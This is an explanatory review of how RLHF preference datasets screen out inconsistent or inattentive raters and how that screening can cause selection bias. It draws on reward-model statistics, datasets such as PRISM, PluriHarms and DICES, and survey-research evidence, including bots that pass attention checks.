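# Selection bias from removing inconsistent raters from human preference data

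## How preference data are collected and how raters are screened out

Preference data are records of people's judgments about the outputs of AI models. A typical record contains a prompt, two answers from a model, and one person's choice between them. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the judgments, called raters, are crowdworkers, contractors or students who compare or score outputs and sometimes score prompts.

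Some raters click without reading, and others read carefully but still choose A from a pair one day and B from the same pair the next. Projects therefore often apply a quality filter, which is any rule that removes a rater, or some of a rater's answers, from the dataset. But the people who fail a filter may also judge differently from those who pass it. If they are more relaxed about harmful content, for example, removing them makes the data look cleaner but also makes the public seem stricter than it is. Statisticians call this error selection bias, and it arises when the people kept in a sample differ from those left out in the thing being measured.

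Researchers disagree about how to handle inconsistent raters. Some would remove them, some would keep them, some would remove them and then correct the result statistically, and some would keep every answer but estimate how much randomness each rater's choices contain. The right approach depends largely on what "inconsistent" means in a given project, because the usual filters measure quite different things.

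### From comparisons to a reward model

To train InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became the pattern for later chatbots, OpenAI had raters rank k answers to the same prompt, which yields k(k−1)/2 pairwise comparisons (Dsouza and Kovatchev, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, 2025). Ranking four answers, for example, yields six comparisons. Most developers have since asked raters to choose between two answers instead.

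To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which recent work such as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) still uses. Each answer has a value u, and the probability that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

If two answers have equal values, a rater has an even chance of choosing either. If the values differ by 1, the probability of choosing the higher-valued answer is 73%, and if they differ by 3, it is 95%. The reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs the answer's value, u. Training adjusts the network so that chosen answers get higher values than rejected ones, by margins that fit how often raters chose them.

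The basic form of the model assigns one set of values to all raters, so it can't distinguish raters who waver from raters who disagree with each other. Suppose raters pick A over B in two-thirds of comparisons. The best-fitting gap between the values of A and B is ln 2, or about 0.69, whether every rater leans weakly toward A and picks it two times in three, or two-thirds of the raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

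A quality filter changes the share of raters who prefer each answer, and therefore the values estimated from those shares. If six of ten raters choose A and four choose B, the gap between the two answers' values is ln(6/4), or about 0.41. Removing two of the raters who chose B raises the gap to ln(6/2), or about 1.10. The new figure may be better if those two were clicking without reading, but it is distorted if they had read both answers and preferred B. Developers can't tell which is true from the comparisons alone, so they look for other evidence about the raters.

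### Attention checks, speed and straight-lining

*Users as Annotators* (2025) lists the standard ways to estimate reliability, including measures of agreement between raters and tasks with known answers. It also notes the basic difficulty that preference questions often have no correct answer to check against.

Preference questions have no correct answer, so some studies add attention checks that do. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) hid three checks among the prompts that raters scored for harmfulness. Each check asked for a score within a stated range, such as 40 to 60. The researchers excluded anyone who failed at least one.

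Gold questions are similar, except that the right answer comes from the designer's judgment instead of an explicit instruction. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which concerns the safety of AI-generated images rather than text answers, included five prompt-image pairs that the researchers considered completely harmless and expected raters to mark as harmless. Because a rater could have a reason for a "wrong" answer, the researchers inspected errors by hand and made allowances for people who chose "Unsure" or left an explanation. A rater who marked everything harmless would pass every check without reading anything, so the researchers also flagged anyone who gave that answer more than 35 times.

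That last rule is a check for straight-lining, the habit of giving the same answer every time. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of judgments about the beauty of images, uses a more formal version. The researchers computed the share of each rater's ratings that equaled that rater's most frequent value, and flagged anyone whose share was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. Speed checks also compare each rater with the group. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, counted how often each rater finished in less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time.

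These checks are attractive because none of them directly compares one rater's opinions with another's. They can still flag sincere raters. Someone who thinks that nothing in a set of images is harmful will honestly give every image the same rating, and will probably do it quickly.

### Agreement with other raters

Other filters score raters by how well their answers match everyone else's. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods: Cohen's kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE. It ranked raters by each score and treated the lowest as spammers.

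Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement expected by chance. If p is the observed share of matching answers and c is the share expected by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). For example, if two raters match on 80% of items and each answers "safe" 70% of the time, they would match by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, so kappa is 0.22/0.42, about 0.52. Fleisig and colleagues averaged each rater's kappa over all possible partners.

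CrowdTruth represents an answer as a row of zeros and ones, with one digit per option, and measures how similar two rows are. Each rater gets one score for similarity to other individual raters and another for similarity to the pooled answer of everyone else. The version that Fleisig and colleagues tested multiplies these scores and gives less weight to disagreement on items that divide the whole group.

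CrowdTruth's developers built it because they thought disagreement was informative. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) write that they want to find raters "in constant disagreement" and not to punish dissent from the majority. Their tasks included spotting medical relations in sentences and describing sounds, where a persistent outlier probably is careless. But their main rule marks a rater as a spammer when the rater's agreement scores fall outside one standard deviation for the task. If scores followed a bell curve, about one rater in six would fall that far below the average on any single measure, however conscientious the group. A rule like this badly needs manual checks, and Dumitrache and colleagues did check samples by hand.

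MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a probabilistic model that assumes every item has one true label and gives each rater a competence, θ. For each item, the rater is working with probability θ and gives the true label. Otherwise the rater is spamming and picks a label by personal habit, such as nearly always answering "No". The true labels, competences and habits are all unobserved, so an algorithm estimates them together from the raters' answers, searching for the combination that best explains the data.

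MACE was designed to combine answers, giving more weight to competent raters, but other researchers have also used a threshold on θ to exclude raters. The model assumes that each item has one true label, so it can explain any other label only as spam, even on a question of taste, where raters can sincerely disagree.

### Agreement is not self-consistency

Self-consistency is whether a rater's own answers fit together, regardless of how other raters answer. A rater can be highly self-consistent and still have low agreement with others, though the two are easily confused because both are discussed as reliability. For example, a rater with unusual but settled tastes will agree with few people and never contradict herself. High scores on both don't show that a rater is paying attention, because someone who answers "safe" to every item in a dataset where most items are safe will score well on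 both without reading them.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's data allow a rough comparison of how often raters agree with themselves and with each other. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 items from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, once by choosing between two answers and once by scoring each answer separately. When two students made the direct choice on the same item, they gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time. A single student's direct choice matched the verdict implied by their own separate scores 60% of the time. The chance-corrected figures are a little further apart, at 0.40 for two students and 0.50 for the same student. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two formats measure somewhat different things, so this isn't a pure test of how stable a rater's judgments are, but it should make one wary of treating disagreement with others as a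 sign of a bad rater.

### Repeats and retests

A consistency check tests whether one rater's answers fit together, and the simplest is to ask the same question twice. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF judgments reflect real preferences, defines temporal consistency as the share of repeated items on which a rater gives the same answer both times. Scores on a scale count as the same if they are within some margin, for instance 15 points out of 100. Two other measures test whether a rater's answer stays the same when the question is reworded (framing consistency) or when the two options appear in a different order (order consistency). Cross-item consistency is the correlation between a rater's scores on different items that are supposed to involve the same value.

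*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a recent retest rate for AI preference data. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer drew on stored memories about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

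Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so 68% is not high. But the measure is somewhat strict, because raters could answer "about the same", and moving from a slight preference to a tie counts as a failure to repeat. The gap between strong and slight preferences is what one would expect if people waver more when two answers are close, but the sample is tiny, with 46 pairs in one group and 29 in the other, so the gap could easily be chance.

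Small samples are a general problem when judging individual raters. A dataset may have enough repeated items to describe its overall consistency but far too few per rater to justify removing anyone. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, so that every rater has 15 to 20 repeats. They estimate that 500 extra judgments at 50 cents each would add $250 to a job that costs $5,000. But a rater who would repeat 70% of choices in the long run can easily score anywhere from 50 to 90% on 15 repeats.

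### Counting cycles

Raters can also contradict themselves without being asked the same question twice. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single ranking fits all three choices. This pattern is called a cycle or an intransitive triple.

The statistician Maurice Kendall, working with Bernard Babington Smith, gave a way in 1940 to count cycles without inspecting every triple. Let a rater compare each of n options with every other, and count how many comparisons each option wins. The number of cycles is

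d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½ × (the sum of the squared win counts)

Suppose a rater compares four answers and prefers A to all the others, B to C, C to D, and D to B. The win counts are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 12. The first term is 4 × 3 × 7/12 = 7, so d = 7 − 12/2 = 1, which counts the one cycle, among B, C and D. If the rater had ranked the four answers consistently, the win counts would have been 3, 2, 1 and 0, their squares would have added up to 14, and d would have been zero.

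Someone who answers at random produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because three comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes and two of them are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). A rater with a cycle rate near 25% may be answering at random, but careful raters produce cycles too. A rater who values three answers at 2, 1 and 0 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula will produce cycles in about 13% of such triples, about half the random rate, even though the rater's values are stable. A high count may only mean that the answers were about equally good.

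Cycle counts also require one rater to compare every pair in a set of answers. A dataset with one comparison per prompt has no triples to check. A rater who ranks several answers or scores them on a scale can't produce a cycle, because if A is above B and B is above C, then A is also above C.

### The inconsistency ratio

Ghafouri and colleagues designed an inconsistency ratio for raters who have scored many different prompts, without requiring repeats or full sets of comparisons. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three models agreed. They then calculated the ratio for each rater in each theme where that rater had scored at least five prompts. The ratio is the variance of the rater's scores within the theme divided by the average variance of random groups of the same size drawn from all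 of that rater's scores.

For example, a rater gives five privacy prompts the scores 40, 60, 60, 60 and 80. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 160. If random groups of five scores from the same rater have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 0.2. Ghafouri and colleagues take a ratio well below 1 as a sign of structured judgment, and a ratio near 1 as a sign that the theme makes no difference to the rater. Dividing by the rater's own baseline keeps people who use the whole scale from looking worse than people who stay near the middle.

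The ratio measures how closely a rater's scores follow the theme of the prompts, which may or may not reflect how stable the rater's opinions are. It does not count contradictions, because some prompts within a theme are far more harmful than others. A rater who gives a mild privacy question 5 and a request for stalking advice 95 is distinguishing sensibly between them, but this raises the ratio. If the rater instead scored every privacy prompt at 80, the ratio would be zero, as long as the scores on other themes varied.

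### What named projects do

OpenAI did much of its screening for InstructGPT before labeling began. It tested candidates and favored those whose rankings of answers and flags for sensitive content agreed with its own researchers' labels. The dataset includes no judgments from rejected candidates, so researchers can't use it to check what those judgments would have added.

More recent projects tend to filter after collection. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports dropping 151 of 972 judgments (16%) for incomplete answers, failed attention checks and other abnormal behavior. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the judgments. These explanations could support another kind of check, because one that fits neither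 answer would suggest that the rater hadn't read the answers.

Some projects remove items instead of people. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a preference dataset covering text, images and other media, dropped 15% of its samples because its raters, a small group of PhD students, could not agree on which output was better. Such a rule keeps all the raters but removes every question on which opinions really differ.

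Checks of self-consistency are much rarer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used RLHF datasets the same person seldom rates the same output twice, so nobody can compute a retest rate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ran a retest but used it to select comparisons rather than raters, keeping only strong preferences for its reward model because slight ones repeated so poorly. *XPASS-Vis*, which collected judgments of beauty rather than of AI answers, comes closest to a true self-consistency filter. It flagged raters whose scores for repeated images differed by far more than the group's average, and this rule and the other checks together removed 16 of 145 people. None of these removal rules uses cycle counts.

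Removed answers are rarely published. Fleisig and colleagues searched 22 datasets for ones that kept the answers of several identified spammers, and wrote to the researchers when the published files were incomplete. They found two they could use. For some of the others, the removed answers had since been lost, and in a few the filter had caught only one person. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, two well-known preference datasets, had no identified spammers. The 22 datasets were not a random sample, so this result can't be used to estimate how often removed answers are available across the field, but it does explain why the same few datasets keep appearing in this debate.

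### PRISM, PluriHarms and DICES-350

PRISM is the broadest of the three datasets that supply most of the direct evidence. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each person chose the topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about values and some about controversies. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the rater placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that raters would not anchor on earlier numbers. Kirk and colleagues accept that this scale adds noise within each person's ratings. Since raters wrote their own prompts, two people seldom judged the same exchange, so agreement filters have few shared ratings to compare. Raters judged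 the same exchange twice only by accident, when they sent the same message again and a model gave the same reply.

For the PluriHarms dataset, Li and colleagues had 100 people in the United States each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful), which gave 15,000 ratings. Raters judged the requests rather than actual answers, scoring how harmful it would be if an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate reply. Li and colleagues generated the prompts with a language model and favored borderline cases, so disagreement should be higher than on everyday requests. They recruited 108 people and excluded eight for failing an attention check. On six extra prompts with obvious answers, the ratings averaged 92 for the harmful ones and 7 for the benign ones. It is therefore hard to attribute any remaining inconsistency among the 100 raters to people not reading the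 prompts.

DICES-350 contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters across age and ethnic groups. All 123 raters, again in the United States, judged every conversation on 16 safety questions, and a conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered "Yes" to any of them. Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving identical labels throughout, and based their results on the remaining 104. The released files still include the 19 raters' answers, marked with a flag, so other researchers can study the filter's effects.

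*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper that analyzes the same ratings together with those of a sister dataset, describes the rule more fully. The researchers write that they first picked out raters who straight-lined, took an unusually short or long time, or disagreed with other raters unusually often, and then inspected each suspect's answers by hand before removing anyone. Because disagreement was one of the grounds for suspicion, if someone treats the 19 as known spammers and finds that they judged differently from the other 104, part of that difference comes from the rule.

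## The case for removing inconsistent raters

The argument for removing inconsistent raters is that their scores may not reflect real preferences. If a rater scores an answer at 90 on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and nothing relevant has changed, it is hard to say which score reflects what the rater wants, and perhaps neither does. If the rater has no view of the answer, keeping both scores does not make the data more representative.

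Random choices also distort the data by pulling results toward an even split. Suppose 70 of 100 raters have a settled view and 80% of them prefer answer A to answer B, while the other 30 choose at random. A then gets 56 + 15 = 71 votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in value between the two answers is ln(71/29), or 0.90, but among the 70 raters with a settled view it is ln(80/20), or 1.39. The reward model therefore underestimates how much people care about the difference. If the 30 tend to pick the first answer or the longer one, the reward model learns that habit as well.

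### Non-attitudes

The idea goes back to Philip Converse, an American political scientist who compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers was low. If people had been changing their minds, the changes should have accumulated, and answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart. They matched about equally well, so Converse concluded in 1964 that many people had no opinion and had answered more or less at random. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

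Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply the idea to RLHF, also draw on later work about why people answer when they have no opinion. Respondents want to cooperate and don't want to look ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of the other answers. Raters are in a similar position, since in many preference tasks they must choose and are paid to do so.

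Ghafouri and colleagues don't think most preference data are like Converse's surveys. Comparing two concrete answers is often easier than judging a national policy, and when one answer is clearly better, raters probably have a stable preference. The researchers expect more trouble when raters have to judge whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or appropriate.

### Four types of response

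Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types and propose a different treatment for each.

| Type | Where the response comes from | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and responds because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot, from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the response with caution |
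| Measurement artifact | The measurement failed, for example because the rater misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | Train on it, using methods that allow for differences between people |

Constructed preferences are familiar from psychology. For example, people react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, though both describe the same odds. Such responses still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference can be reasonable.

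Their proposal is therefore narrower than a general rule against inconsistent raters. It is hard to carry out with the cheapest test, repeating a question, because a changed answer can reflect either a non-attitude or a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest a blunter option, excluding everyone whose consistency falls below a threshold, but warn that this may discard real signal along with noise. The PluriHarms data has no obvious place for such a threshold, because raters' inconsistency ratios vary continuously, without separate clusters of good and bad raters.

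Consistent ratings aren't necessarily valid. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can pass every repeat test even though they are judging different qualities.

### The PRISM repeat cases

To find out what kinds of inconsistency occur in practice, Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for people who had scored the same exchange more than once. They began with 136 pairs in which one rater's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They kept only the pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. This left 44 cases, with gaps of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. They classed 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as measurement artifacts and one (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference.

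One rater scored the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and a model offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rater scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 one time and 15 the other. The constructed preferences involved more debatable answers. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. In one of the artifacts, a model failed to answer the user's question and only repeated it, and the rater scored this reply at 1 one time and 47 another.

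These cases show that a rater's scores sometimes change a lot without explanation. We can't estimate from them how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose the cases for their inconsistency and did not classify repeats on which a rater's scores stayed close.

The classification also depends on interpretation, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody can directly observe whether a rater had a preference, so they asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable one about that kind of content. By this reasoning, a large change in a rater's score for the same greeting is a non-attitude almost by definition. But PRISM raters often scored several answers side by side, so the score may have changed for other reasons, such as the greeting appearing next to a warmer one.

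The topics of the 44 cases weaken the argument for removing people. All 25 non-attitudes involved factual questions or generic remarks, such as greetings and thanks. Ghafouri and colleagues found none in the cases about values, opinions or writing tasks, although they think non-attitudes matter most for value judgments. Only four cases were about values, so this is weak evidence in either direction. If raters have no real preferences about greetings, the natural remedy is to stop asking about greetings, as Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend. Removing the raters is a much bigger step, because it also discards their preferences about everything else.

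The paper also doesn't provide a reliable general rate of inconsistency for PRISM. In the main text, Ghafouri and colleagues count 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 similar ones, or 20%. In an appendix, using the same similarity threshold, they count 24,138 among 43,933, or 55%. The two pools are very different, so combining a rate from one with a count from the other would be misleading. Many pairs in both pools are similar but not identical, so some of the differences in score may be justified.

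Rewording a question can also test whether an answer depends on something irrelevant. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 17% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

The group averages suggest that raters' scores changed for different reasons in the two pairs. For a pair of questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the averages for the two wordings were almost the same (48 and 49) because the rises and falls canceled out. For the reactor pair, 24% changed their scores by that much and the average dropped from 80 to 65, so one wording seemed more dangerous to many people. Removing the raters whose scores changed most would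 reduce the kind of noise seen in the app pair, but a developer still wouldn't know which wording of the reactor request produced the right score.

### Checking answers against official records

Advocates of removal would have a stronger case if they could show that inconsistent or inattentive people give wrong answers. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to show this for judgments of AI output. They gave ten people a test of rational thinking, then asked them twice to mark GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions as correct or incorrect. High scorers on the test repeated 92% of their verdicts and low scorers 45%. Alsagheer and colleagues recommend screening raters in advance. But the study had only ten participants and used questions with right answers, so it provides little evidence about raters who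 compare answers on a matter of taste.

*Three Essays on Survey Methods and Their Applications to Measuring Political Behavior* (Li, 2022) includes a much larger test from survey research. In this study, Li and the political scientist R. Michael Alvarez compared what people said about their voting with official records. Just after the November 2018 election, they emailed 531,777 registered voters in Orange County, California, and 6,952 completed the survey. The researchers then matched the respondents to the county's records, which show whether and how each person voted in past elections, but not for whom.

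The survey included two kinds of attention check. One was a row in a grid of opinion questions with an instruction to select a particular answer, and 15% of respondents failed it. The other was a question about news websites with an instruction to ignore the question and select two named outlets, and 45% failed it.

People who failed the checks gave less accurate answers. When asked whether they had voted in the June 2018 primary, 18.4% of those who failed the grid check answered wrongly, compared with 12.9% of those who passed. For the hidden instruction, the figures were 17.4% and 10.6%. The same pattern appeared in all six elections the survey covered. The differences were smaller for the method of voting (by mail or in person), averaging 1 to 2 percentage points over the two most recent election cycles.

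The checks are informative but crude. More than 80% of the people who failed either check still reported their primary vote correctly, so removing them would mostly discard correct answers.

Removal didn't consistently improve the survey's estimates either. With everyone included, the survey overstated turnout in the June primary by 9.4 points. The error was 9.8 points without the people who failed the grid check and 9.2 without those who failed the hidden instruction. For the November election, the error grew from 2.1 points to 2.5 without the first group and 3.0 without the second. Dropping people who failed removed some false reports of voting, but it also removed many genuine nonvoters, because those who failed had actually voted less often. In the June primary, for example, 64% of those who failed the grid check had voted, compared with 72% of those who passed.

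Removal did help with voting by mail, because people who failed the checks were about as likely to use it as people who passed. The error for the November election fell from 5.5 points to 4.8 with the grid check and to 4.4 with the hidden instruction. Li and Alvarez still advise researchers not to drop inattentive respondents, because researchers usually can't know in advance whether attention is related to what they are measuring.

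### Bias, variance and the number of raters

There is a standard way to state when removal is worthwhile. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance (how much it would change with a different draw of raters) plus the square of its bias (how far off it would be on average). Removing noisy raters usually lowers the variance, and it adds bias if those raters held different views. If the average of all raters is unbiased to begin with, removal helps when

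variance with everyone − variance after removal > (bias added by removal)²

Suppose raters score a prompt for harm from 0 to 100, and the aim is to estimate the average score across all raters. Four in five raters are steady, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The other fifth are erratic, with a standard deviation of 40. The erratic raters are also more lenient, so their scores average 15 points lower. Removing them raises the average by a fifth of 15, or 3 points, so the squared bias is 9 however many raters there are.

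With five raters, the variance of the full average is (4 × 15² + 40²)/5² = 100. Removing the erratic rater leaves four steady ones, whose average has a variance of 15²/4, or about 56. The rule therefore lowers the variance by about 44 and adds 9 in squared bias, so the total error falls. With 300 raters, the variance is already tiny, and removing erratic raters can reduce it by almost nothing.

| Raters per item | Squared error with everyone | Squared error after removal |
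|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 56 + 9 = 65 |
| 25 | 20 | 11 + 9 = 20 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 0.9 + 9 = 9.9 |

The numbers are invented, but a 15-point gap is plausible. Ghafouri and colleagues found a 13-point gap between the more and less consistent halves of the PluriHarms raters.

The bottom row is probably the better guide to training a reward model, even though preference datasets often have only a few judgments per item, as in the top row. A reward model learns from thousands of related comparisons rather than estimating each item separately. Over that many comparisons, random errors largely average out, but a leniency that the removed raters shared does not. The top row fits uses in which each label matters by itself, such as a small test set with a majority verdict on every item.

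The example also assumes that the erratic raters' leniency is a real opinion. If they score low only because they click near the left end of the slider, the 3 points are an error in the full average. Removing these raters corrects the error and gives the more accurate average in every row.

### Fraud and automated respondents

Removing raters is easiest to justify when they aren't people the dataset should represent. A bot has no preferences, and a person who lies about their country to get paid isn't part of the public the researchers wanted to sample. Such raters are hard to find, though, and the usual checks were poor at detecting them even before language models.

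Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, from 2020, covered 62,639 people in six online samples. Pew counted respondents as bogus if they reported living abroad, gave several irrelevant written answers, took the survey more than once or approved of everything. Of the bogus respondents, 84% passed an attention check, 87% did not answer suspiciously fast, and 76% passed both checks. In the sample from a crowdsourcing site, bogus respondents took a median of 701 seconds, compared with 489 for everyone else. Many seemed to be trying hard to give acceptable answers.

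Language models have made the problem worse. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks over 6,000 trials. Its answers were also consistent with one another. For example, when it posed as a parent over 65, it reported spending no time at children's sports events. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) also concludes that language models answer typical attention checks at least as well as people do, although some of the AI agents in its tests identified themselves as AI and declined to take part.

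A quality filter can therefore increase the share of automated answers. Suppose 10 of 100 accounts are automated and a project uses a check as hard as the hidden instruction in Orange County, which 45% of people failed. About 50 of the 90 humans remain, along with nearly all ten automated accounts, so the automated share rises from 10% to about 17%. A repeat test would probably have a similar effect, because people sometimes change their answers, while a program with a record of its earlier answers can repeat them. A reward model trained on the filtered preference data would learn partly from another language model's output, and those answers would look like the most reliable in the dataset.

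How often this happens is disputed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older crowdsourcing site. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests they came from simple scripted bots that ordinary checks can still catch. When the researchers had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure of quality. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine the tool.

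*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), a more open study, found higher rates. It tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests worked well, but an ordinary attention check did not. The most effective test was based on typing patterns, such as an unusually fast or even rhythm. On seven online platforms, between 6% (Prolific) and 41% (MTurk) of respondents failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. An agent designed with advance knowledge of all the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run per survey, and the survey paid $1.

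Other work also suggests looking at how people enter their answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that when an agent imitates a whole respondent, software that looks for machine-written text does little better than chance, but traces in the agent's behavior remain useful. A human who consults a chatbot is a harder case. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better could easily pass a repeat test.

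Zhang and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that removal can correct a result. They asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After responses that failed a detection test were removed, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failed responses may have come from people who used AI against the rules. These people might sincerely see nothing wrong with it, and removing them would make the public look more disapproving than it is.

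## The case for keeping inconsistent raters

Health economists debated whether to remove inconsistent respondents well before RLHF existed. To learn what patients and the public want from health care, they often run discrete choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between hypothetical options, such as two screening tests that differ in accuracy, waiting time and cost. The data look much like comparisons of chatbot answers, and economists analyze them with close relatives of the Bradley-Terry model.

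Many discrete choice experiments test whether respondents choose rationally. The most common test includes a dominated option, which is worse than the alternative in some respect and better in none. Researchers also repeat questions, or look for people who always decide by a single feature, such as price. *Respondent Understanding in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Pearce, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 75 health studies that considered whether respondents understood the task. Of these, 22 relied on tests within the survey, and 14 of those 22 used the results to exclude people. At least two of the 14 did so only as a comparison and kept everyone in the final model.

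### Deleting "irrational" answers

Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, urged caution about deleting answers that fail tests of rationality. They argued that some of these answers are not irrational, and that deletion can remove valid preferences and introduce selection bias. Deletion also leaves less data, which makes the estimates less precise. They thought that random utility models, which treat choices as partly random, might account for many of the answers researchers delete. Bradley-Terry is one such model.

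Rezaei and Patterson (2015), in *Detecting, Non-Transitive, Inconsistent Responses in Discrete Choice Experiments*, explain Lancsar and Louviere's reasons more fully. A badly designed survey can make sensible people look irrational. For instance, if it leaves out quality, people may infer quality from the price. Someone who always picks the most accurate test may have stable values and just care a great deal about accuracy. Other economic theories of choice also allow behavior that the standard theory rules out, such as favoring an option because it is a compromise between two extremes.

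Some later researchers took the advice. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, an Australian study with 161 respondents, reports that 91% passed a dominance test and 77% gave the same answer to a repeated question. Dropping those who failed the dominance test did not change the estimates. Dropping those who changed their answer to the repeated question reduced statistical power but left the relative sizes of the estimates unchanged. The researchers kept everyone. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of the students in each of four professions chose a dominated option. The researchers kept them too, reasoning that such answers may reflect legitimate ways of deciding. Neither survey seems to have had many careless respondents, so these results provide little evidence about a crowdsourced dataset full of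 bots.

### Reasons behind the failed tests

The obvious way to find out whether people who fail the standard consistency tests are irrational is to ask them what they were thinking. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009) did this in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, interviewing 18 members of the public in the United Kingdom face to face. Each person thought aloud while making ten choices about bowel cancer screening. The options were described by five features, each with three levels. The researchers then compared the test results with the reasons people gave.

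The tests labeled some people irrational even though the reasons they gave aloud were sensible. When people chose an option that looked worse on paper, they often did so because they had inferred something the question left out. Some assumed that a more expensive screening test would be better. Healthcare Economist's *think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009), a blog summary of the study, quotes one respondent as saying that "if you pay more you are obviously going to get more". People who seemed to decide by a single feature did so because they valued it very highly, not because they wanted to save effort, as researchers often suspect.

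Another respondent, who was unemployed and couldn't afford a price of £48, considered the cost at first but stopped doing so as the questions went on. Such a respondent could easily answer the same question differently at the start and at the end, and so fail a repeat test for a reason other than carelessness.

With 18 interviews, Ryan and colleagues could establish that such reasons exist but not how common they are. Thinking aloud may also change how people answer. It could make them more careful than they would be alone at a screen, or prompt them to invent a reason for a choice they made without one.

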